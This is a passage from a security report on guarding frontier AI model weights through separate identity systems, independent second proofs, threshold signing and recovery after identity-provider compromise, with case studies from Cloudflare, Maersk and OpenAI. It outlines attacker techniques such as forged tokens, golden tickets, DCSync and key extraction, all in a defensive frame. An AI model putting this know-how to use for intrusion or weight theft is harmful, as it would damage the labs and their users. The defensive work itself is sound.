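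The EU code is less demanding. It is voluntary, and European Commission guidance limits its safety and security chapter to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026.

Companies that sign the code commit to multifactor login, limits on shared accounts and strong tools for managing access. They must explicitly authorize each person and program that can reach unreleased weights. They must also run background checks on people who could gain access to those weights or to the systems that manage access to them. These checks should cover identity administrators, even if they never work with a model.

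A lab could meet these requirements with one identity provider for the office and the weights. However, the code also requires each company to name the attackers it intends to stop and choose adequate measures against them. The list must include insiders, criminals and other non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the company expects. A lab that names intelligence agencies would find it hard to justify a single tenant for both, given the attacks it fails to stop.

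### Whether a lab can run a separate system well

A small team may run an identity provider worse than a large vendor would, and take longer to fix flaws in it. RAND recommends large, trusted platforms mainly for small and medium-sized organizations. It sees more reason for custom work at SL3 and above, as long as the lab builds on well-established software.

An identity provider that a lab runs itself can be much smaller than a vendor's and doesn't have to be reachable from the internet. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, with a strict limit on output, and would let only 20 copy them. An identity system for about 100 people needs no customer accounts, outside applications or automatic connections to other companies.

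The earlier example used an invented yearly chance of 0.2% that someone exploits a flaw across the vendor's service. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an intruder reaches the network where the lab's own provider runs. The lab's provider is then safer in this respect if fewer than 4% of those intruders could break it, because 5% of 4% is 0.2%. If the lab's provider were open to the internet, any attacker could try to break it, and the lab would lose most of this advantage.

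Microsoft's experience is another argument against separation. It once recommended a separate Active Directory forest (a group of domains under common control), known as the red forest, only for administrators' accounts. The main forest trusted it, and Microsoft's *Implement ESAE forests* describes a setting that limited administrators' logins to particular computers. Ordinary employees kept their existing accounts, so the change affected only IT operations staff.

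*Microsoft's Red Forest Is End of Life, What Now?* (Bresman, 2021) reported in March that Microsoft had retired the red forest design. Microsoft explains that the design was complex and expensive to run and protected only the administrators of on-premises Active Directory. By then, many customers also had powerful accounts in the cloud. Microsoft now recommends cloud-based controls that cover more people and take less time to set up. It still accepts the old design for some isolated sites without cloud services, and does not consider it urgent for customers to remove a red forest that works properly.

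These are good reasons for an ordinary company to avoid a red forest, but weaker reasons for a lab to avoid a separate identity system for weights. Microsoft still runs a similar design internally, which it attributes to the extreme security needs of its cloud services, and a frontier lab's needs are arguably closer to Microsoft's than to a typical customer's. The red forest also had to stay connected to the systems its administrators managed, whereas the weights environment and the office directory don't need to trust each other.

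Separation also slows research. If 100 people each lose five minutes a day to a second computer and login, the lab loses about eight hours of work a day, roughly the time of one full-time researcher. Waiting for code reviews could take much more time. RAND suggests that at SL4, changes to the code that controls access to weights should take effect only after a delay of at least 24 hours, partly so that an intruder with several employees' devices can't propose and approve a change overnight.

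Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce this burden by keeping most experiments out of the weight enclaves. Inside an enclave, researchers can't write and run code interactively, and every program must be tested and signed before it runs. Elsewhere on the isolated network, people and AI models can try out new code quickly in confined environments.

This works less well for researchers who study a model's internal workings, because many of their tools need the full weights. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how far to restrict such access. Some thought a lab could not protect its weights unless it cut the number of authorized people to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. RAND's most flexible option for these researchers is a room with an isolated network, where they can run any code but can't bring in or take out electronic devices.

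## Requiring independent proofs before weights can be read

A separate identity system for the weights environment keeps out an intruder who controls only the office directory. But the lab then depends on that second system to control who can read the weights. Someone who steals its signing key, takes over an administrator's account or finds a flaw in its software can get in without touching the office systems.

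A lab can remove this single point of failure by requiring two proofs from anyone who wants to read weights. One could be a login at the corporate identity provider, and the other a signature from a key that the weights environment has registered itself. An intruder who controlled the identity provider could block researchers but could not read the weights with that access alone. The drawback is that an outage at the identity provider also stops access to the weights.

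The two proofs have to be independent, meaning that no single theft, administrator or software flaw is enough to get past both. A password and a hardware key aren't independent if the same identity provider checks them, because an attacker who can forge that provider's tokens needs neither.

### A key that the relying party checks

Temoshok and colleagues define three federation assurance levels for logins that pass from an identity provider to a relying party. At the first two, a bearer token is enough. At the third, FAL3, the employee must also prove to the relying party that they hold a particular key. This check is meant to protect against a compromised identity provider.

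FAL3 allows two arrangements, which protect a lab differently. In one, the holder-of-key assertion, the identity provider's statement names the employee's key. The relying party trusts that detail as much as the rest of the statement, so a thief with the token-signing key can forge a statement that names the thief's own key. The forgery fails only if the relying party also checks the key against something the thief doesn't control, such as a certificate from a separate issuer.

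With a bound authenticator, the relying party keeps the public key in its own record of the employee:

1. The researcher logs in at the corporate provider, which issues a signed token for the gateway in front of the weights.
2. The gateway checks the token and looks up the researcher's public key in its own records.
3. The gateway sends a new random number to the researcher's hardware key, which signs it.
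4. The gateway checks the signature and opens a session only if both the token and the signature are valid.

A thief with the corporate signing key can forge a valid token for any researcher but can't produce the hardware key's signature, and someone who steals only the hardware key has no valid token.

Registration is the weak point. Temoshok and colleagues let a relying party accept an employee's own key on first use, in a procedure that must time out within five minutes. A thief with a forged token could register a key before the researcher does. The relying party must notify the employee about a new key, for example by email, but an intruder who controls the corporate login may be able to delete that email. Enrolling keys in person, as in the joining procedure described earlier, avoids this problem, and the guidance allows it.

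The gateway also has to ask for the key every time. Under the guidance, the identity provider marks tokens meant for use with a bound key. If the gateway asked for the key only when it found this mark, a forger could avoid the check by leaving the mark out.

This is the most mature method in this section. The guidance has been final since July 2025, the hardware is widely available, and a lab can add the check to its own gateway without waiting for a vendor. Hardware keys can still fail because of the software around them. *Pass-the-Passkey Bypasses MFA Without Breaking FIDO2* describes how the security company SpecterOps found that Windows had stored old YubiKey signatures in readable event logs. According to SpecterOps, Entra ID accepted these signatures again, so an attacker could impersonate a privileged user without the key. A gateway that uses a new random number for each login, and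 accepts each answer only once, would reject an old signature.

### Two approvers from two issuers

Requiring two people to approve access doesn't stop someone who has stolen an identity provider's signing key if both approvers log in through that provider. The thief can submit a request as a researcher and approve it as two colleagues. The lab can prevent this by having each approver log in with credentials from a different issuer.

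Suppose a researcher needs to copy a checkpoint to another cluster.

1. The researcher submits a request that names the files, destination, reason and end time. The gateway calculates a hash of the request.
2. A colleague logs in through the corporate provider and approves that hash.
3. A member of the weights security team logs in through the weights environment's own provider and approves the same hash.
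4. The gateway checks each approval against the issuer assigned to that approver. It confirms that three different people took part, then allows the copy until the end time.

A thief with the corporate key can forge the request and the first approval, but not the second. Step 4 assigns an issuer to each approval because the thief could forge both if the gateway accepted them from either issuer. The gateway also needs a record of which accounts belong to the same person. Otherwise, someone with an account in each system could approve twice.

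Two-person approval is an established practice, but a lab would probably have to write the rule about separate issuers itself. Standards for recording such approvals are at an early stage. *EP Multi-Party Quorum* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format in which two or more named people each authorize one exact action by signing it on their own device. The proposal is an individual's draft and expires in March 2027 unless someone renews it.

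### Adding a user's key to the login token

OpenPubkey, developed by the access-control company BastionZero, ties a user's key to an ordinary ID token through the token's nonce field, without requiring any change at the identity provider.

1. The user's software creates a key pair and hashes the public key together with some other data.
2. It sends this hash to the identity provider as the nonce.
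3. The provider copies the nonce into the ID token and signs the token as usual.
4. The software attaches the original data and signs the result with the user's private key.
5. The server that the user wants to enter recalculates the hash, compares it with the nonce and checks both signatures.

Someone who copies only the token can't make new signatures with the user's key, but someone who steals the provider's signing key can forge a token that contains the hash of their own key. Heilman, writing for OpenPubkey's developers, gives the example of a thief who uses Google's stolen signing key to link a key to another person's identity. To counter this, the developers add a second party, the MFA-Cosigner, which authenticates the user separately. If servers also require the cosigner's approval, a thief has to defeat both parties. A lab could run the cosigner inside the weights environment, under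 different administrators from the corporate provider.

*OIDC²* (2023), which proposes a similar system, criticizes OpenPubkey for letting the application that requests the login choose the nonce. A malicious application could put its own key there and then pose as anyone who logged in to it. OpenPubkey defends against this by accepting tokens only from trusted applications, but *OIDC²* objects that ordinary users can't easily tell which those are. This is less of a problem for a lab, whose administrators can approve one login program for weights and reject tokens issued to any other. They should not skip this check. At OpenAI, a forum login led to employee accounts, and without the check, an intruder in a similar forum could collect tokens tied to their own key.

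BastionZero built OpenPubkey into its commercial product for server access. The method suits a lab's command-line tools and servers better than it suits purchased web applications, which would need new code to check the extra signatures.

### Splitting the signing key between servers

Threshold signing splits a signing key into shares held by separate servers, so a thief cannot copy the whole key from any one server. A minimum number of servers must cooperate to sign a token.

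The RSA signature described earlier is s = h^d mod n, where h is the hash of the token and d is the private number. A provider can split d into two shares, d₁ and d₂, that add up to d. Each server raises h to the power of its own share, and multiplying the results gives the normal signature:

h^d₁ × h^d₂ = h^(d₁ + d₂) = h^d (mod n)

With very small numbers, let n = 33, d = 7 and h = 5, and split d into 3 and 4. The first server calculates 5³ mod 33 = 26, and the second calculates 5⁴ mod 33 = 31. Their product is 806, and 806 mod 33 = 14. Signing with the whole key gives the same answer, because 5⁷ mod 33 is also 14. Applications can check the result with the usual public key, so they don't need to change.

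A thief who steals one share can't sign anything with it. The servers can also replace their shares regularly, for example changing 3 and 4 to 5 and 2. The total is still 7, but an old share no longer works with a new one, so the thief has to steal both shares between one change and the next.

Each server must also check the login for itself. If the second server signs whatever the first one sends, an intruder on the first can get any token without stealing the other share. PASTA, a 2018 design for password logins, splits both jobs among *n* servers. Any *t* of them can check a password and issue a token together, but a smaller group can do neither. PESTO, a later design, requires every server to take part. According to *A Holistic Approach to Enhanced Security and Privacy in Digital Health Passports* (2021), an attacker would have to control all of PESTO's servers at the same time before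 they could start guessing users' passwords. However, one broken server stops all logins. Requiring only two of three servers keeps logins working if one fails, but also lets an intruder succeed by controlling two.

Threshold signing does not protect a token after the servers have issued it. A thief who copies a bearer token from a laptop can still use it, so a lab would also need to bind sessions to devices or require a separate key at the gateway.

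The method is also the least ready for a lab to adopt. In *Stateless 2PC Signatures for Internet-Scale Authentication and Authorization*, Adjedj, Couteau and colleagues (2025) were still designing a two-party scheme that could work with industry standards and handle large numbers of requests. Cryptocurrency companies already split their keys this way, but some have made serious mistakes. In *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2023) extracted whole keys from several flawed threshold systems. Depending on the attack, this took a million signatures, 256, 16 or just one. A lab that wrote its own threshold software could easily end up with weaker protection than a hardware security module provides.

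### How much a second proof helps

The benefit depends largely on how often one event defeats both systems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such an event has a 2% chance of happening in a given year. If it doesn't happen, an intruder has a 10% chance of taking over the corporate system and, independently, a 5% chance of taking over the second system.

| What an intruder has to control | Calculation | Chance in a year |
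|---|---|---|
| The corporate system | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 | 11.8% |
| The second system | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 | 6.9% |
| Both systems | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Either system | 0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) | 16.2% |

Requiring both systems cuts the risk by almost two-thirds compared with requiring only the second. About 80% of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Multiplying 11.8% by 6.9% without accounting for that cause gives 0.8%, about a third of the true figure.

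Of three ways a lab could spend its effort, halving the chance of the shared cause lowers the total most, from 2.5% to 1.5%. Adding a third system with its own independent 5% chance of failure lowers it to 2.0%, and halving the corporate system's 10% chance of failure lowers it only to 2.2%.

The last row of the table describes an easy mistake to make. If a recovery procedure accepts either proof alone, the lab is worse off than with a single system.

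In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic listed the main ways it expected attackers to try to reach its weights. They included employees' devices, suppliers, cloud services and physical attacks, any of which could defeat two identity systems at once. Likely shared causes include:

- **One administrator for both systems.** An attacker could steal both sets of credentials from that person, or use bribery or threats.
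- **The researcher's computer.** Malware can wait until the researcher has supplied both proofs and then use the open session.
- **A common supplier.** Both systems may run in the same cloud, contain the same software library or rely on the same model of hardware key.
- **A common recovery route.** A help desk or mailbox may be able to reset both logins.

The calculation is rough in other ways. It counts any year in which both systems are breached, even if the lab repaired the first before the intruder entered the second, which overstates the risk. It also assumes that breaking into one system doesn't help an intruder break into the other, but an intruder who reads office email can learn who runs the second system and when they are traveling.

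### What labs say about approval

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that more than one person must approve access to weights. Anthropic's May 2025 report describes a system it calls two-party control. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still listed approval by a second employee. It also said that users of privileged cloud accounts had to log in again every hour, and that sensitive systems refused valid credentials from unapproved network locations. The company did not claim that these measures would stop advanced nation-state attackers or "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as people who have access to systems that process weights or can request it. Many approvers may belong to that group, so the claim did not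 cover two colleagues who agree to steal a model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights, alongside multifactor login and detailed logs. The company's 2024 description of its research systems gave more detail on how approval worked, but noted that research sometimes made exceptions necessary, with other controls to compensate.

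Neither company says in these documents whether the requester and approver log in through different identity providers. If they share one, a forged token might bypass the approval.

Approval also protects only the access that people have to request, so reducing the number of accounts with standing access matters as much as the approval rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a company-wide effort begun in April reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. OpenAI said in August that it had also reduced standing privileges in its research environment, but neither company gave numbers.

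### Approvers who click through

An approver who sees hundreds of legitimate requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's February report describes this problem with its coding agent, Claude Code, where employees review many of the commands it proposes. Their review appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost all the commands they reviewed were harmless. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments. Neither case involved requests to access weights, which are rarer and may be reviewed more carefully.

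Careless approvals could roughly double the overall risk in the earlier example. Suppose an intruder who controls the corporate system submits a false request, and a genuine approver in the second system accepts it without checking 30% of the time. The chance of getting past the second proof rises from 5% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 33.5%. The overall risk then rises from 2.5% to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.335, or 5.3%.

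A lab can help approvers by sending them fewer requests and showing which files would go where. Before approving a large copy, the approver should speak to the researcher in person or call a number from the weights team's own records, since an intruder may control the researcher's chat account. The security team can also submit false requests as a test and measure how many are approved.

### An administrator who can change the rule

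If one administrator can reduce the required approvals from two to one, an attacker needs only that administrator's account. The same is true if the administrator can register a new hardware key for a researcher, replace an issuer's public key at the gateway, or give someone direct access to the storage. Each of these changes should require the same two independent approvals as reading the weights.

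The rule also has to apply to whoever owns the cloud account that holds the weights. The lab could do this by encrypting the weights and splitting the decryption key between the two systems, so that neither system's administrators can decrypt them alone. It would then need protected backups of both parts of the key, since losing either would make the weights unreadable.

Exceptions weaken the rule because if one manager can grant them to meet a deadline, one proof is effectively enough to read the weights. In 2025, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. A lab should make exceptions expire automatically and require both systems to approve them.

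### Software that reads weights all day

A model that serves customers may run on thousands of machines, and each one loads the weights whenever it restarts, so people can't approve every load. If the lab gives these machines standing permission, an attacker can bypass the rules for people by taking over a machine or forging its credential.

Two engineers, each vouched for by a different issuer, can review and sign each version of the serving software in advance, and the machines that hold weights run only signed versions. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard requires signed code in weight enclaves. They also call for dual authorization of critical operations involving the most sensitive models.

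The machine can also supply two proofs of its own. The lab's credential issuer authenticates the job, and a key built into the AI chip proves which hardware is running it. If the storage encrypts the weights so that only an approved chip can decrypt them, a thief with the issuer's signing key could download the files but not read them.

Current chips don't fully support this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on protections in the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and that chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data, and current products have no mechanism to prevent that.

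Labs have begun to work on parts of the problem. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic said it planned to move systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. The check could reveal a substituted model but would not stop someone from copying the original.

Because approved software can still have flaws, Thiergart and colleagues also require a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit would apply to every program inside, including one with valid credentials and two genuine approvals.

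## Rebuilding trust after an identity system is fully compromised

An intruder with full control of an identity system can log in as any administrator, create new administrator accounts and lock out the real administrators, so the lab can no longer use that system to tell who its administrators are. It also can't safely discuss the problem by email or chat, because the intruder may be reading both.

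Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that an intruder at Cloudflare read internal tickets about the company's response to the Okta breach a month earlier. Microsoft describes a criminal group, Octo Tempest, that poses as victims' security chiefs and as outside incident response firms. During a recovery, a caller who claims to be the head of security and asks for a new administrator account could therefore be the intruder.

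### The order of recovery

Much of the public guidance on this problem dates from the SolarWinds campaign. Microsoft's *Advice for incident responders on recovery from systemic identity compromise* (2020) appeared within days of its discovery. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* followed in May 2021, for US federal agencies. A lab could adapt their advice like this:

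1. The response team moves to phones, laptops and messaging accounts that have never depended on the lab's identity system.
2. Team members confirm one another's identities in person and hand out new credentials.
3. The team blocks the routes by which model weights could leave.
4. It investigates quietly, listing every account, key, application and device that would let the intruder return.
5. It disconnects the network from the internet and removes everything on the list in one planned operation.
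6. It replaces keys, passwords and other credentials, working only from clean computers.
7. It reconnects systems in stages and watches each one for signs of the intruder.

A team that takes the recovery steps in the wrong order can undo its own work. If it announces the plan by office email, the intruder can read it and prepare. If it removes the first back door as soon as it is found, the intruder learns of the investigation and can add others. New passwords are of little use if administrators type them into computers that the intruder still controls.

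Blocking the routes out at step 3 conflicts with secrecy, because an intruder copying files will notice when the transfer stops. Microsoft acknowledges the tension between investigating fully and stopping the attacker quickly. For most companies, a few more days of quiet investigation may be worth the risk. A lab has less reason to wait once the intruder can reach model weights, since it can search for back doors later but can't take back a copied model. The lab could describe the block as network maintenance, though a careful intruder may not believe this.

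CISA warns that evicting an intruder requires three to five days without an internet connection. Agencies had until July 16, 2021, or 90 days after discovering further activity by the intruder, to finish the eviction.

CISA has since turned some of this advice into a planning tool. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes a web application that matches investigators' findings to a database of more than 100 countermeasures. Jermaine Roebuck, a CISA official, said that organizations had struggled for years to choose the right steps and put them in the right order.

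### Confirming who the administrators are

Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise* suggests that responders first communicate by phone and encrypted messaging, then create a new Microsoft 365 tenant with accounts only for the people who need them. It warns responders not to mention the new tenant in their old email.

Those accounts are only as trustworthy as the check on who receives them. A lab can't rely on its online staff list, because the intruder may have added a name to it. The team could start with a few people who have worked together for years and meet in one room. To add others, they would check each name against a printed staff list that predates the intrusion and have someone who knows the person vouch for them face to face. Each member would then receive a new hardware key and a clean laptop.

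The lab should also verify the identities of outside experts. It should call the incident response firm at the number on a paper contract and have someone meet the firm's staff when they arrive. An administrator who lives far away may have to travel before regaining access. This will delay some repairs, but only a small group needs administrator rights in the first few days.

### Resetting the krbtgt account twice

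If the lab runs Active Directory, the intruder may have copied the krbtgt key to forge golden tickets. Invalidating the stolen key takes two resets of the krbtgt password, because domain controllers keep the two most recent passwords so that tickets made just before a change keep working. After only one reset, a golden ticket made with the stolen key can still work.

Microsoft's *AD Forest Recovery reset the krbtgt password* requires a ten-hour wait between resets because tickets last ten hours by default. A lab with a longer ticket lifetime has to wait longer than that lifetime. If an employee gets a ticket at 7:55 and the team first resets the password at 8:00, a second reset after 18:00 does not disrupt the employee, because the ticket expires by 17:55. A second reset at 9:00 would invalidate the ticket and might come before every domain controller had received the first new password.

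The intruder's golden ticket also keeps working during those ten hours. CISA has the team disconnect from the internet before the first reset, which should prevent an intruder outside the network from using the ticket during the wait. The team can remove known malware in the meantime, but should not restart network equipment until the second reset is complete, since a restart could interrupt the reset.

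CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) warns that after the reset, some non-Windows computers may be unable to get new tickets until their old ones expire. A domain that has never changed its krbtgt password may also have trouble copying the new password between controllers, because its old keys use outdated ciphers. Read-only domain controllers have their own krbtgt accounts, which need separate resets.

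Resetting the krbtgt password twice accomplishes little if the intruder can still use DCSync, because they can request the new key as soon as it exists. The team has to remove unauthorized replication rights first.

### Replacing the signing certificates

An organization that signs its own tokens with AD FS also has to replace its signing certificate twice, for a similar reason. Microsoft's *Emergency rotation of the AD FS certificates* explains that Entra ID keeps both the current certificate and the previous one. If the team replaces the certificate only once, Entra ID may still accept tokens signed with the stolen key.

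1. The team removes the intruder's access to the AD FS servers, or builds new servers.
2. It creates a new certificate and starts using it immediately, without the overlap of a routine rotation.
3. It creates a second new certificate and sends both to Entra ID, which pushes out the old one.
4. It deletes the old certificate from the AD FS servers and checks that Entra ID no longer lists it.
5. It sends the new public keys to any partner or application that doesn't fetch them automatically.
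6. It revokes refresh tokens, so that everyone has to log in again.

Some logins may fail right after an emergency key change, and again after five days, when AD FS by default makes the second certificate its main one. CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* (2025) advises against using backup certificates stored on the AD FS servers. An intruder who copied the main certificate could have copied those too.

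A flaw disclosed in July 2026 gave many organizations a reason to consider this procedure. According to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-56155* (2026), AD FS could leave overly broad permissions on the container holding the keys that protect its signing keys. Anyone who could read the container could decrypt the signing keys. The October 2026 update corrects the permissions automatically, but a thief who copied a signing key before then can still use it. 1898 & Co.'s *Threat Hunt Plan* (2026) reports that attackers exploited the flaw before the first fix, and recommends replacing the certificates twice if an organization can't rule out theft.

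### Removing the intruder from the cloud

Replacing certificates doesn't remove a federation partner that the intruder has added. Microsoft considers it safest to end federation altogether and let Entra ID handle logins while the team repairs the on-premises systems. Before cutting the connection, the team should record which identifier links each on-premises account to its cloud account, because it will need this to reconnect the accounts.

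Applications take longer to check. CISA's *Remove Adversary Certificates and Rotate Secrets for Applications and Service Principals* (2025) recommends checking when each application appeared, who approved it, what it is allowed to do and where it has logged in from. The intruder may also have added a credential to a legitimate application, so the team has to check the credentials of applications it recognizes. Removing the wrong application or credential can stop a service that employees depend on.

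The team should also delete every registered device and second factor that nobody can account for, and then revoke all sessions. If it revokes them while the intruder still has an administrator account, the intruder can log in again.

CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) notes that access tokens already in use can keep working after the revocation. The team should therefore watch for new accounts and applications until the last old token expires.

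If a cloud vendor holds the token-signing key, the lab has to ask the vendor to replace it. The lab should stop accepting that vendor's tokens for anything important until the vendor confirms that the key has been replaced.

### Cleaning up or starting again

Microsoft says an organization can regain control with high confidence even if its investigation is incomplete, but only with major disruption. Most of the organizations Microsoft has helped chose instead to remove what the investigation had found.

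Repairing the existing directory depends on finding nearly every way back in that the intruder left. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 20, and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently. The chance that they find all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% for each, it is about 82%, so even a thorough investigation can still leave the intruder with access. Building a new directory avoids much of this search, provided the team doesn't copy old accounts and permissions into it without checking them.

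| What the team knows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The intruder read data on a computer but shows no sign of having changed it | Keep the computer and replace any credentials it held |
| The intruder changed a computer | Erase it and reinstall its software |
| The intruder controlled the directory briefly, and logs they could not edit cover the whole period | Clean up the directory and replace all credentials |
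| The intruder controlled the directory, but a backup predates the intrusion | Restore the backup in isolation, then replace all credentials |
| Nobody can tell when the intrusion began, or important logs are missing | Build a new directory |

CISA gives the rules for individual computers in the first two rows. The rest are judgments, and a lab could reasonably rebuild sooner.

To restore an Active Directory forest, the team recovers one domain controller per domain from backup, starting with the forest's root domain. According to Microsoft's *AD Forest Recovery steps for restoring*, the team does this in isolation, cleans the recovered controllers, reconnects the domains and then adds the other controllers. Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* stresses that the backup must predate the cause of the failure. This can be difficult after espionage, because the intruder may have been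 present for months, and a backup old enough to be clean will lack recent accounts and changes. It will also contain old passwords and an old krbtgt key, which the intruder may have.

Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* is mainly about failures and states that it doesn't cover how to secure a forest after a hack. Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* says its advice may not help an organization repair a compromised Active Directory, but can help it secure the next one.

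A lab that uses only cloud services can rebuild by opening a new tenant and moving people and data into it, which could take months for a large office. A separate identity system for the weights environment is much easier to replace. If it has 100 users and each in-person enrollment takes 20 minutes, four teams could enroll everyone in a little over eight hours. That is quick enough for the lab to rebuild the system even when it only suspects a takeover.

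### Four missed credentials at Cloudflare

After the Okta breach of October 2023, Cloudflare set out to replace thousands of exposed credentials. It missed one access token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed nobody used them. On November 14, about four weeks later, an intruder began trying them.

The next day, the intruder got into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. Over the following days they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's and installed software to control the server remotely. Either one would let them return if Cloudflare disabled the stolen account. They also viewed 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories.

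On November 23, Cloudflare learned from an automated alert that the intruder had added a service account to an administrator group. Cloudflare disabled that account 35 minutes later and the invented employee's account 48 minutes after that. It removed the remote-control software the next day. The intruder's last known activity came about 18 hours after Cloudflare disabled the first account. Cloudflare had good reason to act quickly, but the delay shows that an intruder can stay active while a company removes their access piece by piece.

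Prince and colleagues describe a much larger cleanup afterwards. Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. The intruder had also tried and failed to enter a new data center in Brazil. Cloudflare sent the equipment there back to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway. The most urgent work continued until January 5. The security company CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

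Cloudflare believes a state was responsible for the intrusion. The intruder never controlled Cloudflare's identity provider, Okta, which rejected their attempts to log in. A lab whose identity provider was compromised would have at least as much to check and could trust fewer of its records.

### Maersk's surviving domain controller

The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild after an attack that destroyed its directory. On June 27, 2017, malware called NotPetya crippled its network within seven minutes. Bekker (2018) reports that Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which backed one another up by copying data among themselves. This plan failed because the malware wiped all of them at once except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* cautions that the story of the controller in Ghana comes from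 journalists, not from an official forensic report.

Maersk needed nine days to restore Active Directory after an attack in 2017. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* quotes its security chief, Andy Powell, as saying this was "not good enough" and that the target was 24 hours. The company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, and put the cost of the attack at $250 million to $300 million.

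Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports that the malware that hit Maersk did not infect its Linux machines, mainframes or storage network, so the company could recover data from backups. A lab's Linux training cluster might likewise survive an attack on its Windows systems, but an intruder who had taken over the cluster's directory could wipe the cluster too.

The copy in Ghana was useful because it escaped NotPetya, which destroyed data. After an intruder has secretly taken over a directory, a surviving controller may contain the same false accounts and permissions as the others. The lab needs offline backups from several dates so it can restore one made before the intruder arrived.

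### OpenAI's code-signing certificates

A company can sometimes delay revoking a stolen certificate if it has another way to block misuse. In May 2026, malware hidden in TanStack, a widely used set of open-source libraries, infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attacker took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. Those repositories included the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications.

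A code-signing certificate shows that a program came from a particular company. It doesn't give access to accounts, as a token-signing key does, but a thief could use it to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended their sessions, replaced the credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It found no misuse of the certificates and no sign that the attacker had reached customer data or the company's intellectual property.

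OpenAI announced the incident on May 13 but scheduled the full revocation of its old macOS certificate for June 12, because revoking it immediately could have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. In the meantime, it arranged to block new notarizations under the old certificate. Notarization is Apple's separate approval of a Mac program, and macOS by default refuses to open programs without it. OpenAI also said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse.

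This was a reasonable trade-off because a thief needed both the certificate and Apple's approval. Most applications that accept a login token have no such second check, so a lab should stop trusting a stolen token-signing key immediately. It could wait briefly before doing so at a gateway that also requires a hardware key registered independently of the identity provider.

The two infected devices lacked new settings that would have blocked the malicious package. OpenAI was still rolling out those settings after an earlier supply chain attack. A recovery plan can fail in the same way if the team marks a fix as complete before it reaches every device.

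### Whether training and serving must stop

Stopping a training job doesn't protect the weights, because the files stay in storage. The team first has to block outgoing connections and replace the credentials that can read the files. Whether the job can continue depends mainly on what the weights environment trusted.

| Situation | Training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| The weights environment has a separate identity system, and nothing suggests the intruder entered it | Continue, but accept no code or logins from the office | Continue, with closer monitoring |
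| The weights environment accepted logins from the compromised system | Block outgoing connections, save a checkpoint and pause | Stop, or move to newly built machines with new credentials |
| The intruder may have run software on the cluster | Pause, preserve memory and disks for investigators, then rebuild | Stop until the lab has rebuilt the machines |

CISA allows an organization to leave uncompromised systems running if it can conclusively identify all the compromised ones. It also warns that an intruder with many stolen credentials will often look like an ordinary user. A lab that uses one identity system for everything will rarely be able to identify every compromised system in the first few days.

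A five-day pause would lengthen a 90-day training run by less than 6%. Stopping a public model could do far more harm, because customers may depend on it and some will leave. A lab can reduce that harm by keeping signed serving software and a protected copy of the weights ready to load onto clean machines.

The intruder may also have changed the training code or the weights. Before restarting, the team should compare both with hashes recorded outside the compromised system. If the hashes don't match and nobody can explain why, the lab should go back to an earlier checkpoint.

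### Judging whether someone copied the weights

An access log normally records the name in the token. If the intruder could forge tokens, an entry under a researcher's name doesn't prove that the researcher opened the checkpoint. Interviewing the researcher may help, but people forget what they opened weeks ago.

Investigators can begin by comparing the tokens that applications accepted with those that the identity provider issued, as described earlier. 1898 & Co. recommends going back at least 180 days. The comparison won't expose genuine tokens that the intruder obtained with administrator rights.

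Evidence that doesn't depend on account names is more useful. Network equipment can measure how much data left the environment, and storage systems can count how much each machine read. Suppose the intruder had access to a 4-terabyte checkpoint for 60 days, and the lab can explain all outgoing traffic except 200 gigabytes. At most 5% of the checkpoint could have left in the unexplained traffic. If the intruder first shrank the model to a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely, up to 20% could have left.

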